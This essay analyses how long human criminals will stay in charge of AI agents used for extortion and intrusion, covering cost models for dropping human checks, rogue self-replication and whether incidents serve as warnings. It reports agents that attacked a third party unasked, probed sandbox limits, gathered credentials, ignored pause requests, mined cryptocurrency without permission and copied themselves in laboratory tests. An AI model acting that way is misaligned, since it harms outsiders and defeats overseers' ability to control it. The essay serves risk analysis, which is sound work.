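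This specialisation also weakens the argument that the need to launder money keeps operators in charge. An operator who already pays a specialist to launder money could let an agent hire the same specialist. A person would still do the laundering, but would have no say in the victim, the method or the ransom.

Accounts that require an identity raise the same problem. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that fund themselves, points out that an agent is not a natural person and would struggle to use a bank, so it would depend on services that accept cryptocurrency. Criminals already work around many identity checks. Hughes and colleagues saw more discussion in 2026 of "phone farms", collections of real mobile phones that let one person run many accounts without triggering a platform's device checks. Somebody has to buy the phones and plug them in, but that work doesn't involve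 directing the crime.

Trust is harder for an agent to obtain. Criminals who buy stolen access or hire a launderer can't sue if the other side cheats, so they rely on reputation. Forum members in the Hughes study complained about accounts that used AI-written posts to build a reputation, which suggests that an agent without an established reputation would meet suspicion. But an operator with a well-known account could lend it to the agent, at the risk of losing it if the agent behaved badly.

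Negotiating with victims is probably the weakest reason for a person to stay involved, since it is mostly reading and writing. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the emails of 150 Enron employees. Without human help, the model found that an executive was having an affair with a colleague, which a criminal could use for blackmail. An agent might settle for too little, but the operator can set a minimum payment in advance.

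Fear of the police is a much better reason for operators to stay in charge, because only the operator can go to prison. An operator can give an agent the ransomware groups' usual rule against attacking hospitals, but the agent may fail to detect that a small software company runs a hospital's appointment system. A cautious operator would therefore want to see the list of victims, even if they never looked at the agent's commands.

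Operators also want to be paid, and they may not be if an agent loses the decryption key or invents a payment address, as JADEPUFFER's may have done. But they can guard against this without supervising the campaign. It takes a few minutes to write their own wallet address into the software and keep the key themselves.

### Why approval may become too expensive

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sets out the opposite case as a threat model, a description of an attacker's aims and resources. Its attacker wants money, has good technical skills and is limited mainly by a shortage of human labour. The attacker can use the best AI agents, through a company's service or on their own machines, and connects them into an automated pipeline that finds flaws, exploits them and turns the resulting access into money. The attacker has no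 state backing, inside access or new way to break encryption, and cares about total profit across many victims rather than any particular victim.

The argument builds on a formula from Carlini and colleagues:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

The cost of building an exploit hardly depends on how many people use the software, so human attackers concentrate on popular programs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 10,000 users and an attacker can make $1 from each. The attack loses $40,000 if a skilled person needs $50,000 worth of time to build the exploit, but earns $9,500 if an agent builds it for $500. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to make a lot of neglected software worth attacking.

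Agents could also tailor an attack to each victim, which used to take too much human time to be worthwhile except against rich targets. Carlini and colleagues searched all the Enron emails for passwords, card numbers and social security numbers for about $60 to $100 with the cheapest models, or less than a dollar per employee. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a laboratory prototype that cost about $0.70 per run in commercial model fees. It argues that automation would make small victims profitable for gangs that now prefer large ones, whose payments averaged more than $2 million by 2025.

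Operators can also tolerate failed attempts when each one costs little. Carlini and colleagues reason that if 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. That is true of harmless failures, but an attack on the wrong victim can harm the operator far more than one lost attempt.

Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that criminals will avoid tools that are costly, noisy and prone to error. They reply that phishing kits were unreliable at first and still made money, and that agents can transform crime without replacing people entirely. This is a good reply to doubts that criminals will adopt agents, but it leaves open whether people will stay in charge, because an operator could still make every important choice when the work is partly automated. Their threat model also includes turning access into money, but they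 don't explain how the money reaches the attacker, which Hughes and colleagues consider much of the difficulty. Both papers may be right about the criminals they cover, since one describes a capable group and the other mostly studied small-time fraudsters and hobbyists.

Having a person approve each step adds delay as well as wages. If an attack needs 40 approvals and each takes 15 minutes, the attack takes ten hours longer. That could matter in a race to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, and such races do happen, since the attackers behind exploit_agent had a script for removing rivals' hidden web pages. The delay often matters less after the break-in, because attackers may have days before they are detected. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that the median company takes ten days to detect an intruder.

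Competition could push operators to drop checks they would prefer to keep. Hughes and colleagues describe a harsh market in which criminal businesses have no outside investors and respond to falling returns by increasing volume. For example, some people who earn advertising money from low-quality websites now use AI to produce many more pages as each page earns less. If extortionists also increased their volume this way, an operator who reviewed every command could not keep up. But even in their most extreme scenario, in which anyone can buy a "crime gang in a box", the researchers expect some human labour to remain, because makeshift tools break and the police and technology companies keep changing their defences.

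### What each kind of check would cost

The comparison below uses invented numbers. Each attempt costs $20 in computing and servers, a paying victim yields $3,000 after the launderer's fee, and human time costs $25 an hour. A person who approves every step spends two hours on each attempt and raises the chance of payment from 2% to 3% by catching errors. Without a human check, one attempt in 1,000 hits a forbidden target, and the operator would pay $100,000 to avoid the consequences.

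| Per attempt | Person approves every step | Person checks only the victim | No human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and servers | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Human time | 2 hours, $50 | 6 minutes, $2.50 | None |
| Expected income | $90 | $60 | $60 |
| Expected loss from forbidden targets | None | None | $100 |
| Expected profit | $20 | $37.50 | −$60 |
| Attempts one person can cover in 160 hours | 80 | 1,600 | No limit from human time |

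If the operator ignored the risk of hitting a forbidden target, the campaign with no checks would earn $40 per attempt, twice as much as the one with full approval. When the operator accounts for that risk, a six-minute look at each victim is the best choice. Removing that check pays only if the expected loss falls below $2.50 per attempt, which means that the agent hits a forbidden target less than once in 40,000 attempts or that the operator has little to fear from the police. An operator could also replace the person with a second model that screens victims, but would then have to trust that model.

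Approving every step is profitable when a victim is worth more than $5,000, because it costs $50 per victim and raises the chance of payment by one percentage point. If there are only 80 suitable victims, each worth $300,000, an operator who approves every step earns about $714,000, compared with about $478,000 with no checks, even before counting any forbidden targets. People are therefore likely to supervise attacks on a few rich organisations for longer than attacks on thousands of small ones.

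A general condition in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) shows why low success rates matter. An attack pays when

benefit × (1 − chance that the defender blocks it) > cost.

If a successful attempt is worth $3,000 and each attempt costs $70, including full approval, more than 2.3% of attempts must succeed to make a profit. Without approval, each attempt costs $20 and the required rate falls to about 0.7%. An agent could then be profitable while failing more than 99% of the time, provided its failures caused the operator no further losses.

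The example also shows how the shortage of labour can move to another part of the business. A person who checks 1,600 victims in a month can expect 32 of them to pay. If each payment takes five hours of negotiation and laundering, that adds 160 hours of work, a second full-time job. Cheaper break-ins would then bring in little extra money until agents or hired specialists took over the negotiation and laundering too.

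### Which decisions the arguments affect

The table applies the arguments to the seven decisions in the checklist: technical steps (1), flaws (2), victims (3), servers and accounts (4), extortion and payment (5), the next campaign (6) and the aim (7).

| Argument | Decisions | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Laundering and identity checks | 4, 5 | People keep doing some of the work, perhaps without deciding anything |
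| Trust and reputation | 4, 5 | A person's established account stays useful |
| Negotiation | 5 | Little need for a person who has set a minimum price |
| Police attention and forbidden targets | 3 | Good reason to keep a check on victims |
| The wish to be paid | 5, 7 | Good reason to control the wallet and insist on profit |
| Scarce labour and cheap failures | 1, 2, partly 3 | Good reason to drop approvals when victims are many and small |
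| Speed and competition | 1, 2, 6 | Some reason to drop approvals, mostly in crowded markets |

These arguments suggest that people will fairly soon stop carrying out the technical steps and choosing which flaws to exploit, but will keep setting the aim and deciding where the money goes for much longer. They will probably stop choosing the victims sometime in between. This fits the reported campaigns, as far as investigators could document them.

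An operator can control the aim and the money without supervising the agent much, by settling both in the opening message. An operator who wants to be paid but doesn't care where the money comes from has an economic reason to set profit as the goal, but no strong one to specify extortion rather than theft. Most operators will probably specify the crime anyway, since doing so takes one sentence and a vague instruction might lead the agent to look for legal freelance work.

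### Rogue replication, with no operator to pay

If no person expects to receive the money, no one has an economic reason to keep control of it. METR described this possibility in 2024 as the "rogue replication" threat model, which Air and colleagues summarise as agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such agents would fund themselves partly through crime and spend the proceeds on computers to run more copies of themselves.

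*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), an earlier METR report, lists the abilities this would take. An agent would have to make money, "for example through freelance work or cybercrime", use it to obtain computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and switch strategies when one failed. The list omits escaping from a developer, because someone might already have leaked or stolen the model. The agents of 2023 were far from able to do all this. For example, one assigned to steal a particular student's password researched a different person with the same name.

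Several of these steps look much more feasible now.

| Step | Evidence up to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make money | Simulated thefts with mixed results, and one attempt at unauthorised cryptocurrency mining |
| Obtain computing power | Agents took over laboratory servers and some of OpenAI's own cloud computers, but none is known to have paid for servers with criminal income |
| Install working copies | Done in the laboratory, including copies that made further copies |
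| Change strategy after a failure | Seen in JADEPUFFER and the Hugging Face break-in |
| Evade shutdown for months | Not shown |

The evidence on making money is the most uneven. An agent can steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and receive the money directly without negotiating with anyone. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), the most profitable model made $45.5 million in simulated attacks. But *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) gave five agents six hours on each of 22 real incidents, and none produced a profitable attack. *CyberChainBench* came three months later, but its better result doesn't necessarily show progress because the two studies used different cases and scoring. Outside such tests, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that researchers affiliated with Alibaba caught an agent trying to mine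 cryptocurrency without permission during its training.

Air and colleagues tested copying most directly, by telling agents to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there. Among runs in which the agent didn't refuse, Claude Opus 4.6 installed an open-weight model 81% of the time, and Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, copied itself 33% of the time. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others on three continents in two hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. The servers were easy targets because each had one planted flaw, no defences and login details that the agent could find.

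An agent of this kind could avoid some of the obstacles that keep people involved in ordinary crime. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is almost the same as acquiring resources, because it is easy to exchange for goods and services. An agent could pay its hosting bill in cryptocurrency without first converting it to cash, although a host might refuse money from a known theft. Air and colleagues put the rent for a suitable processor at $1 to $2 an hour, so a single $3,000 ransom would cover two to four months.

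Ability doesn't show that an agent would try. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 agents in realistic work settings without telling them to copy themselves. According to Air and colleagues, more than half attempted it under operational pressure when they had access to a computing cluster. Using a cluster they were given is very different from stealing money from strangers to rent one, and AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its own tests by December 2025. A person could also deliberately start such a system and leave it to run, having chosen only its aim.

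Whether the copies would multiply depends on how many servers each one attacks before somebody shuts it down. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, the population grows if each copy attacks four servers, which leaves 1.32 new copies on average, but dies out if each attacks only two, which leaves 0.66. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that copies which earn more or hide better would outcompete the rest, but that requires copies to differ, and those in the demonstration ran the same model with the same instruction.

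Real servers would be harder to break into, and few servers reachable over the internet have processors powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues gave their agents the address of each target, and expect finding suitable servers to be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

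## Whether such crime would warn of the risk from autonomous AI

As human operators give less direction, more of what happens in a crime depends on what the AI chooses to do on its own. Some of those choices may become visible while the harm is still small. If an agent told only to "make money" robbed a clinic, people would learn what such an agent chooses, and could restrain AI systems before one did something much worse. The crime would work as a warning only if investigators could tell that the agent had made the choice, and if enough people acted on that in time.

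### Arguments for and against warning shots

Most writers on warning shots have accidents or attempted takeovers in mind rather than crime. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, used a strict definition in a 2020 discussion, *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*. An event had to change the minds of more than half of the governments, researchers and other relevant people who dismissed existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. Kokotajlo's example was an AI that tries to take over the world but gets no further than North Korea.

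Kokotajlo thought such events unlikely because few AI systems would be able to do frightening damage yet fail at a takeover. A system in that range would probably realise that it was too weak to take over, and wait. Kokotajlo put the chance that a system would make an attempt anyway, knowing it had a 1% chance of success, at about 5%.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even COVID-19 would probably fail Kokotajlo's test as a warning about pandemics. Christiano expected many smaller failures that look like malice, such as AI employees embezzling money and AI assistants threatening their users. He expected people to gradually eliminate these, until only patient and treacherous systems still failed. Whether the earlier failures had served as a warning would then depend on how far people were willing to generalise from them. An AI employee that embezzled money would closely resemble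 AI-driven crime, except that no criminal would be operating it.

Another participant suggested that a dangerous system might defeat itself by damaging the machine it runs on. OpenAI's agents did something similar on a small scale when their activity crashed the service that hosted their message board.

*Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay written before the Hugging Face break-in, gives newer reasons to expect partial failures. Developers retrain and replace models often, so a model that expects to lose its present goals has less reason to wait and might act early and clumsily. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so they can more easily overestimate themselves. The essay claims only that the chance of a warning shot is not negligible. Its political argument is stronger, since governments tend to regulate after a failure, and an incident lets advocates ask for a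 response to something that has already happened.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that people would probably learn the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. A disaster that humanity survives almost has to involve a much weaker system than the kind the book warns about. AI companies could then blame the person who misused it, or argue that a smarter model would have noticed the misuse. AI-driven crime is especially easy to explain away like this because there is usually a criminal to blame.

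*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay from the summer of 2026, lists criteria for a useful warning. The event has to be likely, early enough, sudden, unexpected and vivid. People have to attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development as a result, and someone needs to have a policy ready. The essay applies these criteria to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security community. People do remember the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which never reached the pipeline's controls but led to fuel shortages and panic buying across the southeastern United States.

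The public therefore seems to respond more to disruption than to technical sophistication, and it may pay equally little attention to whether a person or an AI made the decisions. An agent that chose 40 small companies by itself and extorted them would be valuable evidence about AI, but it would probably get less coverage than a person who used a chatbot to help shut down a hospital.

### What one incident is worth as evidence

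An incident supports a claim only if the incident is likelier when the claim is true. The claim here is that AI models commonly tend to act harmfully when nobody has asked them to. Bayes' rule gives the effect on someone's belief:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(incident | tendency common) ÷ P(incident | tendency rare).

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the tendency is common, which is odds of one to four. The table uses invented probabilities of an incident.

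| What a person decided | Probability if the tendency is common | Probability if it is rare | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| The victim and the sum, but not the method | 7% | 5% | 26% |
| Only to "make money" | 8% | 2% | 50% |
| Either every step or only to "make money", and nobody can tell which | 13% | 7% | 32% |

When the operator dictates every step, the model's dispositions don't affect how likely the crime is, so the probability that the tendency is common stays at 20%. When the operator is in charge in name only, the crime is four times as likely if the tendency is common than if it isn't. Seeing such a crime therefore raises the odds that the tendency is common from one to four to even, or 50%.

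The last row, for the ambiguous case, adds the probabilities for the two kinds of crime it could be, assuming that only one of them happened. The belief rises to 32% rather than 50% because there is no good record of the operator's instructions. Victims can't supply that record. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only because OpenAI came forward, and a criminal whose agent chose the victim has strong reasons not to. Unless police or researchers recover the instructions, even a crime with a nominal operator will usually raise the belief about as much as the ambiguous case does.

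*What happened*, a policy analyst's post on the Hugging Face break-in, calls it a "clean" warning shot because AI was unambiguously at the centre of it. The first difference it lists from GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign, is that nobody prompted the choice of victim. The calculation supports putting this difference first, because GTG-1002's operators typed in their targets.

News that an incident has occurred also becomes less informative as people run more agents. Suppose one run in 1,000 goes badly wrong if the tendency is common, and one in 100,000 if it is rare. Over a million runs, at least one incident is almost certain either way, so learning of one should hardly change anyone's estimate. The number of incidents should change it a great deal, because we would expect about 1,000 if the tendency is common and ten if it is rare. A count would have to allow for agents that influenced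 each other. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face shared a message board and came from one company's tests, so they are much closer to one piece of evidence than to 700.

### Blame, safeguards and motives

People who want to play down an incident can nearly always find a person to blame. TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, an opinion piece by Richard Werner of Trend Micro, accepts that OpenAI's agents acted on their own but says this doesn't affect who is responsible. Werner holds OpenAI accountable for building the system, testing it with reduced constraints and failing to contain it. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* rates the attack at the highest level of the security company's own autonomy scale, but treats OpenAI's poor monitoring as the greater concern.

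California takes the same view in its lawsuit against OpenAI, dismissing "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems" and calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

Even if all of this is true, the incident is no less informative, because agents that kept to their assigned task would not have used the weak isolation to attack a third party. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI knew its models can often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to finish their tasks. The state's case depends on the models having that tendency, because the attack would not have been foreseeable without it.

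Blame is a bigger obstacle to learning about AI in an ordinary criminal case. An operator who typed "make money" may be guilty even if the AI chose the victim. Who chose the victim is the most important fact for learning about AI, but it might never come up at the trial unless the defendant raised it as an excuse.

Another objection is that criminals remove a model's safeguards or choose a model that has few, so their agents reveal little about the models that most people use. This would be true if a gang trained a model to look for opportunities to steal, because its thefts would be no better evidence about other models than attacks that a person dictated. The objection is weaker if the gang only removes a model's refusals, since that mainly makes the model obey criminal requests and doesn't obviously lead it to commit crimes that nobody requested.

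The Hugging Face agents also ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to find hidden files, inspect network settings and probe the limits of the tools became more common. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed to what the agents did in July. So reduced safeguards made it easier for the agents to attack, but part of the tendency probably came from ordinary training. OpenAI could trace this because it had the training records. For a criminal's agent, the best substitute for those records would be an unmodified open-weight model. Researchers could give the original model the same instruction many times and see how often it committed crimes.

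The objection about motive is harder to answer. Most of the reported campaigns are evidence of agents' abilities but reveal very little about what they would choose to do. Even if an agent turned to extortion after somebody told it to make money, that would show only that it was willing to hurt strangers to complete a task. Such willingness is a serious problem, but it is different from wanting money or power for itself.

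OpenAI's account hints at something more. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Researchers worry about this because access helps with almost any goal, so agents with different aims might all seek it. But the group was not very coherent. For example, some agents blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause.

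How much an incident counts as evidence depends on which claim we are testing. The Hugging Face break-in is strong evidence that some agents will break rules and harm outsiders to finish a task, but weak evidence about Kokotajlo's patient system, which hides its aims until it can win. Such a system would avoid petty crime because getting caught would spoil its plans. A robbery by some other agent is about equally likely whether or not a patient system exists, so someone who thought there was a 20% chance that one exists should still put the chance at about 20% after the robbery.

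### One "first" after another

Anthropic, Sysdig and Google have each announced a "first", and Otto reports that Google also called its case a critical inflection point. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the July break-in "possibly the first of its kind", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Readers who aren't specialists would probably struggle to tell these claims apart and might reasonably stop trying to.

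*If Anyone Builds It* expects people to disregard AI systems' attempts to escape human control. The early attempts were easy to dismiss because they took place in contrived laboratory settings, and each slightly more competent attempt after that seems like old news. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* makes the same point about cyberattacks, which have grown worse in small steps for years. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that political groups now get their information from such different sources that an incident may no longer get everyone's attention.

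A tenth well-documented case in which an agent picked its own victim would make few headlines, but it would help people who track such cases better estimate how common the behaviour is, if they also knew how many agents were running. Public attention has not obviously faded yet, at least for the Hugging Face break-in, which led to a major lawsuit four months later.

Some people dismiss the announcements as marketing. *What happened* gives a good reply for the break-in. Hugging Face published the main facts before it knew OpenAI was involved, and a company showing off its model would more naturally advertise one that attacks on command than one it failed to control. This reply is much weaker for the criminal campaigns, because companies that sell defences against such attacks announced most of them.

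### How long people would have to act

Even a clear warning helps only if people have time to use it. A rough formula is

time to act = date of catastrophic capability − date of the first crime with a nominal operator − delay before people learn of it.

Catastrophic capability here means that an AI system could do catastrophic harm and people could not stop it. Forecasts of AI-driven crime concern only one of the two dates, and a late forecast can be good or bad news depending on why the crime is delayed. The table illustrates this with invented dates, counted from the start of 2027 and ignoring the time before discovery.

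| Scenario | First crime with a nominal operator | Catastrophic capability | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | 2029 | 2033 | 4 years |
| AI progresses twice as fast | 2028 | 2030 | 2 years |
| AI progresses half as fast | 2031 | 2039 | 8 years |
| AI progresses as assumed, but criminals keep control for three more years | 2032 | 2033 | 1 year |

Nominal operators appear in 2031 if AI progress is slow and in 2032 if criminals are cautious. The dates are close, but people would have eight years to respond to the warning in the first case and only one in the second. A new law that took two years to pass would be in time only if progress was slow.

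The scenario in which criminals cautiously stay in charge of their AI systems is realistic because their reasons for doing so, such as fearing the police and wanting to be paid, have little to do with how capable the models are. If criminals do hold back, crime will be a poor early warning of the risk from autonomous AI, because it will show what AI systems do on their own only after criminals have come to trust them.

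How much warning early automation would give depends on its cause. Some security companies expected crime to be fully automated in 2026. The world would have gained time to respond if this had happened because criminals were unusually reckless, but if AI had been improving faster than other forecasters thought, catastrophic capability would probably have been closer too.

Break-ins that nobody ordered don't require criminals to trust AI, so they can happen sooner. The one at Hugging Face counts somewhat against Kokotajlo's argument about the narrow range. OpenAI's agents could do enough damage to frighten people, but nothing suggests that they could have resisted a determined effort to shut them down. AI systems have therefore been within the range since at least July 2026, although nobody knows how much longer they will stay there.

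One recent result suggests that the time could be short. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), by two Anthropic researchers, examines whether small models could copy themselves between cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters, or weights, got a copy running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the separate steps but make mistakes when they combine them. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed the whole process in a simplified test. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026.

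The system would spread slowly this way, with the number of copies doubling over days. Assuming the number doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month. But there would be no central computer to switch off. If a criminal released such a system and walked away, the first undeniable case of a crime with only a nominal operator might also be one that nobody could easily stop, leaving very little time between the warning and the harm.

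These were simplified tests, and a self-copying program on household devices is far from a catastrophe. The result matters mostly because it shows that agents may gain one of the abilities they need to survive without an operator while criminals are still making some of the decisions.

### What followed the incidents of 2025 and 2026

Companies and governments have so far responded to directed attacks mostly by promoting better defences. When Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002 in November 2025, it asked why it should keep developing models that people can misuse this way, and answered that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". *Warning shots for AI existential risk* quotes this answer and predicts that companies will redirect most public anger about AI-enabled attacks in the same way. Britain's planned network of defensive AI agents and the defence product that Google promoted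 alongside its November report fit that prediction.

This is a sensible response to criminals, since defenders need tools as fast as the attackers'. But it does little about agents that act without orders, and it could increase the number of capable agents with access to sensitive systems.

The Hugging Face break-in led to a wider range of responses. In its August 2026 account, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". This sense of "warning shot" is the relevant one here because it refers to what agents do unasked. OpenAI locked away the main model's weights, delayed training runs for its leading models and put more computing power into monitoring the agents' reasoning. It also promised to keep its safeguards ahead of the models' abilities, "including pacing capabilities when needed",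 though OpenAI itself would judge when that is needed.

Others drew different lessons from the same event. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) presented it as a warning to the defenders of hospitals, banks and utilities, and reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington that week to push for a fast rollout of the company's latest model. Delangue concluded that AI safety needs open collaboration and "broad access to AI for every defender". Neither conclusion involves slowing AI development, which supports the critics who doubted that a warning shot would produce the response they want.

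State governments focused on OpenAI's conduct. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were asking the company to account for the break-in. It describes the model as one that OpenAI had "released", although the main model was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. The mistake matters because a law that covers only released models would not have applied to the prototype. As *What happened* notes, no outside rule specified how OpenAI had to isolate such a model during tests or whether the company had to notify anyone harmed.

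Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the attack and sued it on 16 November. According to Smalley, the state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance, and wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and commissioned an independent one, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

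Those 80 incidents could be the most useful part of the case, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many runs they came from. If the court ordered OpenAI to hand over its records and made them public, researchers could start to estimate how common the tendency is, even though the state's legal claims are about the company rather than its models.

The federal inquiry is harder to connect to the break-in. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began its investigation in the summer of 2026. The break-in became public in July, so the investigation may have started before or after that. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that on 14 October the FTC sent both companies demands of more than 50 pages each, which covered security incidents and safeguards but also marketing and privacy policies. The FTC's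 authority here concerns unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so a company could satisfy the agency by describing its risks honestly without making its agents any safer.

A White House task force also told AI companies in October to report and fix incidents immediately. Curi links this instruction to Anthropic's allegedly "fraudulent" use of government systems, which was separate from the Hugging Face incident.

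| Response | What prompted it | Kind of incident |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic argues for AI in cyber defence, November 2025 | GTG-1002 | Directed attack |
| OpenAI adds safeguards and promises to pace capabilities when needed, August 2026 | Hugging Face break-in | Agents acting unasked |
| White House task force requires incident reports, October 2026 | Anthropic's alleged misuse of government systems | Unclear |
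| FTC demands documents, October 2026 | Safety incidents, along with broader consumer concerns | Mixed |
| California sues OpenAI, November 2026 | Hugging Face break-in and other losses of control | Agents acting unasked |

Calls to slow or halt AI development are the hardest to attribute to the break-in. *If Anyone Builds It* called for a halt in August 2025, 11 months earlier, so the break-in cannot have caused that demand, though it may have won it new supporters. To find out, researchers would need to have asked the same sceptics the same questions before and after July 2026. Two commenters on *Preparing for a warning shot* recognised the break-in as the kind of event the essay had described, but both were on a forum where many people already worried about AI. By Kokotajlo's definition, the break-in was a warning shot only if it changed the minds of people who were not already worried.
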